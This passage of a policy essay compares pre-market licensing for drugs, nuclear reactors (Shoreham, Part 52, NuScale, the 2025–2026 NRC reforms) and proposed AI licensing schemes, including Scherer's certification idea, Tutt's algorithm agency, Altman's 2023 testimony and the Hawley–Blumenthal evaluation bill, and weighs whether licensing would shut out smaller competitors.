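A new company doesn't have to pay for other companies' failures, so direct spending matters more to it than the billion-dollar averages, though its investors do expect a return that covers the failures in their own portfolios. All these totals include some testing that companies would do without a licensing requirement, so none of them is the cost of the licence itself. Grabowski and colleagues attributed to the law more than a third of the increase in cost per drug in the first decade after 1962.

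### Small companies invent, large ones often finish

Small companies have become a major source of new drugs despite these costs. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), companies with annual revenue below $500 million had more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs in the final phase of human trials. About a third of the drugs approved since 2009 came from companies with annual revenue below $100 million, while over half came from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. The costs of approval therefore don't seem to keep newcomers out altogether.

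Many small companies nevertheless sell their drug, or find a larger partner, before the final trials. Suppose those trials cost $150 million and have a 60% chance of success, and that an approved drug would be worth $500 million. The expected profit is 0.6 × 500 − 150 = $150 million, so the trials are worth running. A large company with 20 such drugs can expect about 12 to succeed. A start-up with one drug and $40 million in the bank has to raise most of the money from outsiders, and has a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

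Selling the rights gives the start-up money upfront, usually with further payments if the trials succeed and a share of later sales. The buyer also has experienced trial managers, factories, a sales force and staff who have dealt with the FDA many times. If the FDA does accept one main trial where it used to expect two, more small companies may afford the last stage of trials alone.

The buyer may also own the drug that the new one would have competed with. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, estimated that in 5.3 to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions they studied, the buyer acquired a competing project to shut it down. Most buyers do want the drug, but a start-up that cannot pay for its own final trials has to let another company decide whether they happen, and that company is often a potential competitor.

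## 1974 to 2026: reactor licensing becomes costly and is reformed

Between 1954 and 1978 the federal government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors authorised after that had entered commercial operation by May 2025, according to the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14300* (2025). The administration blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in January 1975. But utilities also stopped ordering reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and borrowing became expensive.

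### New demands on unfinished plants

The first large new requirement came from the National Environmental Policy Act, which from January 1970 obliged federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC's hearing boards considered effects other than radiation only if somebody raised them, and the agency relied on other authorities to judge water pollution. Opponents sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which would release warm water into Chesapeake Bay. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court held that the AEC had to weigh each plant's environmental harms and benefits itself, even if nobody objected.

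The AEC had also planned to postpone this review for plants already under construction until they applied to operate. The court rejected this plan because changing a finished plant might cost so much that the review would come too late to matter. Justice Douglas had made a similar argument about safety in his dissent in the Fermi 1 case ten years earlier. The AEC then had to redo its environmental work on dozens of plants, and licensing nearly stopped for about eighteen months.

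Accidents led to new safety requirements. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that controlled safety equipment, and the NRC later tightened its fire rules. On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation got out.

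The NRC issued no operating licences for nearly a year after Three Mile Island. It then required better operator training, control rooms, instruments and emergency plans at running plants and those under construction. In 1979 it also told owners to check that pipes and their supports, as built, matched the earthquake calculations.

A new requirement costs much more once workers have poured the concrete, because they may have to tear out finished work and the company pays interest while it waits. A company that has borrowed $2 billion at 10% owes $200 million in interest for each year of delay, plus the cost of any new equipment. A construction permit gave little protection against this, since the regulator made its definitive safety finding only at the end.

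### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham plant, east of New York City, in the 1960s, at an estimated cost of less than $100 million. It got a construction permit in 1973 and had essentially finished the plant by 1984. The final cost was about $5.5 billion.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC decided not to license a plant to operate without reasonable assurance that people nearby could be protected in an emergency. Nobody had applied that test to Shoreham in 1973. Long Island is narrow and has few roads out. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

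The company ran the reactor at up to 5% of full power in tests from 1985. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could accept a utility's own emergency plan when local officials would not cooperate, on the assumption that the officials would help in a real accident. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar in exchange for rate increases and other financial relief. Shoreham never operated commercially, and customers paid most of its cost.

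The NRC approved the finished Shoreham plant after loosening the requirement that stood in the way, but state and county politicians stopped it. Although the regulator is usually said to have stopped the plant, its approval is closer to what Douglas had feared, that money already spent would sway the regulator. A single licensing decision in 1973, covering both construction and operation, would have put the argument about evacuation before the spending, but only if somebody had thought to raise it then.

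### Regulation and other causes of rising costs

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight cost of 349 reactors in seven countries. Overnight cost is the cost of building a plant, excluding interest during construction. American costs were rising steeply well before the Three Mile Island accident. For 48 reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, overnight cost rose from $600–900 per kilowatt to about $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. In the other countries, costs usually rose much more slowly, and in South Korea they fell.

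That comparison shows that reactors don't inevitably get more expensive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. South Korea also had one utility building similar plants repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities ordered different designs from different suppliers.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) replied that the study masked the real cost of construction, picked its data selectively and included misleading figures from early demonstration reactors. Gilbert and colleagues objected in the same year that overnight cost excludes interest, and so misses much of the harm from delay. This matters for judging a licence because a two-year regulatory delay can add a lot to the total cost without changing the overnight cost.

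Eash-Gates, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American nuclear plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, hourly labor productivity was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

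Some of the soft costs may also come from regulation. A supervisor who checks welds and files paperwork is counted as labour, even if a rule created the job. The study therefore gives good evidence that poor construction management was a large problem, but weaker evidence that regulation's share of the increase was small. Neither study supports attributing the whole increase to licensing.

### One licence instead of two

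The NRC responded to the complaints in two ways. First, it strengthened its backfit rule, which limits new requirements for approved plants, in 1985 and reissued it in 1988 after losing a lawsuit. Under the rule, the NRC generally has to show that a change would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this test when the change is needed for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with existing rules. Once a company has proved that its plant is safe enough to license, the NRC therefore has to justify most further improvements it requires.

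In 1989 the NRC also created an alternative to the two-step procedure, known as Part 52 after its place in the federal regulations. A reactor maker can have a standard design certified once, for use at many sites. A power company can then apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation and lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC checks the test results, and opponents can get a new hearing only by showing that the plant probably fails one of the tests. Congress confirmed the arrangement in 1992.

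Combined licences removed the risk of another Shoreham but did not make construction cheap. The first reactors to use them were Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia (Power Magazine, *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule*, 2024). They were licensed in 2012, opened about seven years late in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Two similar reactors in South Carolina also had combined licences, but their owners abandoned the reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

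### NuScale, a newcomer paying by the hour

The company NuScale applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small 50-megawatt reactor. NRC staff finished their safety review in August 2020, about three and a half years after accepting the application, and the certification took effect in February 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application. The NRC charged roughly $70 million in fees.

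The NRC charges applicants by the hour for staff time on their case, while existing plants pay annual fees that provide most of its budget. Power Magazine's *Are NRC Fees Limiting Innovation in the Nuclear Industry?* put the 2021 rate at just under $300 an hour. At that rate, $70 million pays for about 240,000 hours. An applicant with an unfamiliar design therefore pays for the regulator to learn about it, and cannot know the total in advance. Drug companies, by contrast, pay a set fee per application.

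The fees were only about a seventh of what NuScale says it spent. As with drugs, most of the cost came from producing the evidence, though NuScale would have had to do much of that engineering anyway.

NuScale's first planned customer, a group of small public utilities based in Utah, wanted a more powerful version of the reactor that needed separate approval. In November 2023 the group and NuScale cancelled the project. The target price of its power had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, which they attributed mainly to interest rates and the cost of materials, and too few utilities had signed up to buy it. The NRC approved the larger version in May 2025, after a review of under two years.

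NuScale is mixed evidence for the moat claim. It got through the review as a newcomer, but it needed enough money to survive years without a product to sell, and its first project ended for reasons other than the review. Experience with the regulator clearly helps in later reviews. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reports that the NRC used 60% fewer staff resources to review Kairos Power's second test-reactor application than its first. A young company like Kairos can gain that advantage, but the next newcomer still has to pay for a first review.

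### Deadlines and caps

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate the NRC charges companies seeking approval of advanced reactors. It also required the NRC to license efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. The reduced rate has taken effect and is $154 for fiscal year 2026, compared with the normal $337 (Electric Energy Online, 2026). NuScale's 240,000 hours would cost about $37 million at the reduced rate and $81 million at the normal one.

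President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to set a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a reactor. The order enforces deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can collect, so the agency has to pay for further work itself. An application isn't treated as approved if the NRC misses the deadline, so the licence does not become a notice rule.

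The Trump administration argues that hourly billing led the NRC to prolong reviews and "maximize fees". That overstates the incentive, because the NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry either way and keeps no profit from a slow review. A fee cap protects applicants from an open-ended bill. It also means a reviewer who asks for another analysis late in the process may be spending the NRC's money instead of the applicant's.

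By late 2026 the NRC had finished only part of the rewrite. In March it expected to meet the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, was saying that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The fee caps are in force, but the NRC still has to deal with the fixed 12- and 18-month deadlines in its rules.

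A final rule on contested hearings applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, instead of afterwards, and the NRC expects most to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers and did not raise the basic standard for admitting an objection.

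Two other proposals would loosen requirements described above. In July 2026 the NRC proposed limiting environmental reviews to effects it has the power to address, which generally means radiation and security, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). The reviews would probably no longer cover warm water in Chesapeake Bay, the complaint that began the Calvert Cliffs case. In November the House passed a bill to end mandatory hearings on certain applications when no affected party asks for one, according to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026). Congress had required those hearings in 1957, after the Fermi 1 dispute.

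### Three permits in 2026

In 2026, the NRC approved construction of three advanced commercial plants. TerraPower's plant in Wyoming will use liquid sodium as a coolant. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, plans a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River. X-energy and the chemical company Dow plan four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott in Texas.

| Plant | Application | Construction permit | Approximate time | Construction |
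|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Wyoming | March 2024 | March 2026 | 24 months | Under way |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | May 2025 | September 2026 | 16 months | No date announced |
| Long Mott, Texas | March 2025 | November 2026 | 19 months | Dow has not decided to build |

The NRC starts counting when its formal review begins, which makes each period shorter. It reported 14 months for Clinch River, four fewer than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Nieh said in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) that Long Mott had also met its 18-month schedule.

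All three companies chose the old two-step procedure and still need operating licences, which brings back the risk that combined licences were meant to remove. The 18 months is also less impressive because the executive order's limit was for permission to both build and operate.

The reviews were still much faster than NuScale's, but the new rules don't explain most of the difference. TerraPower applied more than a year before the order. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) says the NRC approved the plant under its existing regulations, and attributes the speed partly to years of meetings before the company filed a 14,000-page application. TerraPower could also draw on up to $2 billion in federal support, which few newcomers can expect.

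### The licence and its exceptions

A company still cannot run a commercial reactor without the NRC's approval, 72 years after Congress first required a licence. The NRC also still rejects applications that lack evidence. In January 2022 it rejected one from the start-up Oklo because it did not include enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, though Oklo was free to apply again.

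But developers now have another way to run a test reactor. In August 2025 the Department of Energy chose 11 projects for a programme in which the department, rather than the NRC, authorises the reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) reports that seven new microreactor designs achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in 2026, five of them through the department's pilot programmes. One was an Oklo reactor for making isotopes, a different design from the one the NRC had rejected.

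These were short physics tests, and a company that wants to sell power still needs an NRC licence. The department reviews safety documents before startup, but it is also responsible for promoting nuclear energy, as the AEC was.

In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse evidence from reactors authorised by the Energy and Defense departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would bypass independent oversight. The NRC answered that it would still do its own review and that applicants must meet the same requirements. Data from a reactor that has run could be better evidence than the calculations that Fermi 1's builders offered, as long as the NRC can still ask for more evidence.

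### The safety standard

The Atomic Energy Act still requires "adequate protection", but the NRC decides what a company must do to show it. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that Congress requested in 2019, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional alternative to the existing rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Part 53 relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would cause.

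Under the older rules, this method mostly supplements fixed engineering requirements. Under Part 53, applicants propose their own measures of a plant's total risk and show how the design meets them (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). The NRC also dropped a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", saying its general radiation rules were sufficient.

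Fixed requirements written for water-cooled reactors can make little sense for other designs, so a more flexible standard is not necessarily weaker. The NRC, for example, granted TerraPower four exemptions from its existing rules, including one on the analysis of emergency core cooling. But a flexible standard is harder for outsiders to check, because whether a design meets it depends on assumptions about how often parts fail, and nobody has much operating experience with the new designs.

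The NRC may also have less expertise to question those assumptions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported. In November the NRC published a rule that would limit its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had objected to Fermi 1, to reviews required by law and "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the rule will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee would probably still examine a first-of-its-kind reactor under the rule's wording.

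### Who can dismiss the commissioners

The NRC's independence has changed more than the licence or the wording of the standard. Under the 1974 law, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman of the NRC, without giving any of these reasons. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law and long-standing precedent.

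The precedent was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the only possible remaining exception is for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

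The case was not about the NRC, but the NRC seems unlikely to fit that exception, because it issues licences, inspects plants and penalises owners who break its rules. Its commissioners must now expect that a president can dismiss them over a decision.

The White House also has more control over the NRC's rules. An executive order of February 2025 extended White House review to agencies that had been exempt, and a tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) shows that the NRC's proposed rule on fusion machines spent 211 days under that review. Executive Order 14300 added that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", which restores some of the AEC's conflict between promoting reactors and judging them.

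None of this proves that the NRC approved an unsafe plant in 2026. The commissioners voted unanimously for TerraPower's permit after a staff review that began under the previous administration. The operating licence will be a harder test of their independence. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031. The commissioners will then have to decide whether to license a plant on which the company and the government have spent billions, knowing that the president can remove them if they refuse.

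## 2016 to 2025: licensing proposals for AI reach Congress

American lawyers were designing schemes for approving AI several years before chatbots became popular. They usually used the FDA as their example but disagreed about whether an AI agency should have the FDA's power to keep a product off the market.

### Certification in exchange for fewer lawsuits

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies that sold uncertified systems would face much harsher rules in court.

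If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company had been careless in designing, making or operating it. For an uncertified system, the victim would only have to prove that the AI caused the harm. Liability would also be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the full damages from any company that had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. That company would have to recover the others' shares from them.

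Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and victims could prove negligence in a quarter of such cases. Without certification, the company can expect to pay 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million. With certification, it would pay only when victims proved negligence, so it can expect to pay $500,000. It should therefore apply if certification costs less than $1.5 million.

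Shavell's point about firms that could not pay for all the harm also applies here. If the company in the example is worth $100 million, its incentive to certify a system that could do $10 billion of damage is still $1.5 million. Joint and several liability helps a little, because a large retailer might refuse to sell an uncertified product if it could have to pay for all the harm.

To get certified, a developer would test its system in a closed environment, then give the agency the results and the complete source code. The agency would run its own tests and could limit the certificate to certain uses. New versions of a certified system would get a shorter review, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs. If the companies behind a certified system could not pay a successful plaintiff in full, an agency fund would pay the rest. Public money might therefore compensate people harmed by a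 product the government had approved, as under the Price-Anderson Act for reactors.

Scherer's scheme lets developers sell products without a certificate, so it isn't a pre-market licence. A developer has to prove safety to get a certificate, but one that fails only goes without the certificate's protection in court. Scherer chose this design because he thought an agency that could ban AI systems would stifle innovation. He conceded that FDA-style approval might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk", the main risk that later bills addressed.

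### An FDA for algorithms

Andrew Tutt, a Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed an agency that could refuse to approve algorithms. He published a short version on a law blog in March 2016 and the full proposal in *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017).

He doubted that lawsuits could deal with algorithms that learn from data, because it may be impossible to trace a harm to its cause. If a program that screens job applicants rejects too many women, the cause might be its design, a typing error, training data that reflects past discrimination, or chance. This is a problem for Scherer's scheme too, since even under strict liability a victim has to show that the AI caused the harm.

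Under Tutt's proposal, a company would need approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The company would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures were in place against harmful misuse. One federal agency would oversee algorithms in every kind of product, so that cars and drones using the same software would be treated the same.

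Most software would need no approval. Tutt sketched a scale of complexity from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, to Type 4, an algorithm that can repeatedly improve itself. The agency would concentrate on the algorithms hardest to predict and explain. It could also approve an algorithm for limited use, such as driving a car only on motorways, and punish companies that sold it for anything else.

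He also suggested numerical standards. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence. If accidents are independent, a car that only just failed this standard would have an e^(−1.13n) chance of driving n hundred million miles without a fatal accident, which falls to 5% when n is about 2.65. The maker would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the standard, or about 420 million miles with one.

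Few companies could drive that far before selling their first car, so the agency would have to accept simulations, much as the AEC accepted calculations, or start with a limited approval. "Safe and effective for its intended use" is a much less definite standard for a general-purpose AI model than for a car, because a car has a known purpose and a human accident rate to compare it with, and the model has neither.

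Tutt pointed out that Congress had strengthened the FDA after disasters, and wanted lawmakers to create an AI agency before an AI disaster happened. Kefauver had tried and failed to get Congress to strengthen drug regulation before thalidomide.

He also wanted the agency to be independent of politics. He admired the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could not then dismiss at will. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't give the head of a licensing agency that protection.

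### Altman asks for a licence

The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI with nuclear power, saying that people can't build a nuclear plant without a licence from a commission. He asked whether tools like Altman's should need a licence too, and Altman replied, "We've been calling for this."

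John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, later asked the witnesses what rules they would make. Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He also proposed safety standards and tests that a model would have to pass before release, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* reported. Critics accused him of seeking protection from smaller rivals.

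Altman proposed basing the licence requirement on what a model can do rather than on how much computing power its developer used. Developers can't measure a model's capabilities before training it, so a law requiring a licence for training would have to rely on a prediction of those capabilities or on something measurable in advance, such as training compute.

Altman also described how OpenAI decided to release GPT-4, then its most advanced model. The company spent more than six months testing it after training, while also deciding what standards the model should meet. Under a licence, an outside authority would set those standards, and the company could not change them to suit a model it had already built.

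He also gave a reason for releasing models early. People learn what a system can do by using it, he said, so releasing weak systems along the way was safer than building a very powerful one in secret and releasing it all at once. This argument is compatible with his support for a licence, but it shows a drawback of licensing. If each review took a year, the public and the regulator would learn about new capabilities a year later.

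The other two witnesses disagreed about licensing. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has founded AI companies, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread release, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and didn't think a new agency was needed. When Graham pressed her on licences, she said, "some of them potentially, yes". The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

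### From testimony to frameworks

Two months after the hearing, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper gave three reasons why the most capable models needed special rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and copies can spread widely. The last reason is a strong argument for reviewing a model before release, because although the FDA could take Panalba off the market, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

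Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to set safety standards and require developers to register and report. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside review, and monitoring after release. They saw licensing as one possible way to enforce the standards, along with giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations.

In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents.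 The body could audit applicants.

These conditions cover how a company works, and the framework didn't specify a test result that would keep a model off the market. In that respect, the framework was closer to the 1962 law's rules on good manufacturing practice than to that law's rules on drug approval. A company could have excellent testing procedures and still find that its model was dangerous.

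In April 2024, four other senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a licence based on the model itself. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. A developer would have to notify an oversight body before training and get a licence before release. The reviewers would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

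The licence would also determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might be released for anyone to download, and a riskier one only to vetted customers. A cautious reviewer could therefore restrict a model's release instead of refusing the licence, much as Tutt's limited approvals would allow. The senators left open whether the reviewer should be a new agency, an existing one or a group drawn from several.

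The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model bill the same month. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, using measures that included training compute. Developers of the most worrying systems would need permits from a new federal agency, while makers of specialised tools such as self-driving cars could get a quick exemption. Any compute threshold can catch large models that do only one harmless thing, and the exemption was meant to solve that problem.

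| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer must show | Reviewer | Without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Commercial sale or use | The system meets published safety standards | New agency | On sale, with strict liability |
| Tutt | Complexity and danger | Safety, effectiveness and measures against misuse | New agency | Off the market |
| Altman | Capability | Compliance with safety standards | New agency | Off the market |
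| Blumenthal and Hawley | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Sound programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | Independent body | No licence for the company |
| Romney and colleagues | 10^26 operations, plus a general or sensitive purpose | Sufficient safeguards against four threats | Left open | Off the market |

In December 2024 Romney and his colleagues introduced a bill based on their framework, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to deal with the same four threats. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired from the Senate.

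### What the 2025 bill requires

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Developers would have to participate and, on request, give the department the information it needed to run the programme, which could include the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

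The bill would bar anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with both duties. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A developer that refused a request for information could be fined even if it had not released anything.

The department would offer classified tests of how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure or use as a weapon by a foreign enemy. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and safety measures it identified.

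But the bill doesn't set a test that the model must pass or authorise the department to refuse permission. If testers found that a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the department would have to tell the developer and could recommend ways to contain the danger. The bill would still allow the developer to release the model the next day, provided it had participated and handed over everything requested.

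S. 2938 is therefore an access rule rather than a pre-market licence. The developer has to provide evidence, but the bill sets no safety standard for that evidence to meet, so unclear or even alarming evidence doesn't block release.

### Why some reports called it approval

Several accounts made the bill sound stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said it would prohibit deployment until a model met "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) said companies would have to submit information "for testing and approval before deployment". It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

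The sponsors claimed less. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Josh Hawley's office, said developers would have to submit product information before deploying new technology. FedScoop described the requirement the same way, and Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* correctly reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements.

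Ball's description is wrong about the text but could be partly right in practice. The bill doesn't define "participate", and it gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests. An official worried about a model could say the developer hasn't fully participated until the tests are done, or keep asking for more information, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

A developer could answer that the department may request only what is "necessary to carry out the program", and that the program exists to gather evidence rather than block products. A court would probably have to settle the argument. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating when a developer has done enough, and giving the department either a clear power to refuse or a deadline after which the developer may proceed.

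### Gaps in the bill

The ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a system, including by releasing it as open source. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports the bill, regretted this limit in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). MIRI wanted developers to disclose information before training a model or using it internally, because it thinks a superintelligent system would be dangerous even before release.

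The bill may reach a little further than MIRI suggests. The duty to answer requests isn't limited to systems about to be released, so the department could ask about a finished model that a company uses only internally. It is less clear whether the duty applies during training. The bill counts someone as a developer once they take steps to start a training run, but it defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with enough computing power. A company could argue that no such system exists until training has passed 10^26 operations.

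The threshold would also be hard to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress became law. This would protect companies from an agency that wants to expand its authority. But if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would stay outside the programme until Congress acted.

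The definition of an incident, by contrast, is too broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when its designers told it to write 100. This does little harm in a programme that only collects data, but it would be unworkable as a licensing standard because every model would fail.

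### A licence postponed

The bill defers the decision on licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the department would have about nine months of testing to draw on. It would also have to suggest options, potentially including nationalisation, for managing artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise.

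There is a good argument for gathering test results first, as S. 2938 would. The Romney framework would have required "sufficient safeguards" before anybody had agreed on how to measure them. The drawback of waiting is that a dangerous model could appear during that year, and the department would have no new power to stop it.

The programme under S. 2938 would end after seven years unless its supporters could get Congress to renew it, whereas the drug law's burden of proof stays in force unless Congress removes it.

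The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In February 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed but not enacted.

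## 2023 to 2026: would AI licensing shut out competitors?

Critics attacked AI licensing within weeks of Altman's testimony in May 2023, mostly because they thought it would protect companies like his. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the best models, and that the lobbying for it could be seen as regulatory capture (*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, AI as Normal Technology).

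The investor Marc Andreessen was blunter, saying that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers (quoted in Confino 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists supported along with bootleggers who stood to profit. A spokesperson for his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which companies he meant.

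Andreessen has an interest of his own, because his firm invests in start-ups that might have to pay for a licence. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* says the firm built its political programme to give new companies a chance to compete. But he could be right about the effects of licensing, whatever his reasons for opposing it.

Critics describe four ways a licence could keep competitors out: the fixed cost of a review, the delay it causes, standards that suit the methods of established companies, and conditions that a developer can't meet if it lets anyone download its model. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others. For example, public money could pay for a small company's review, but it wouldn't make a downloadable model easier to recall.

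### What a review costs

A fixed review cost would burden small developers more than large ones. If every developer had to spend a hypothetical $50 million on a review, that would be 0.5% of a $10 billion annual budget, 5% of a $1 billion budget and 50% of a $100 million budget.

The obvious remedy is to exempt small companies. The table shows the effect of exempting developers with budgets below $500 million, and then of adding $30 million of free testing by a public laboratory.

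| Annual budget | No exemption | Exemption below $500 million | Exemption and free public testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| $510 million | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| $490 million | 10.2% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million | 50% | 0% | 0% |

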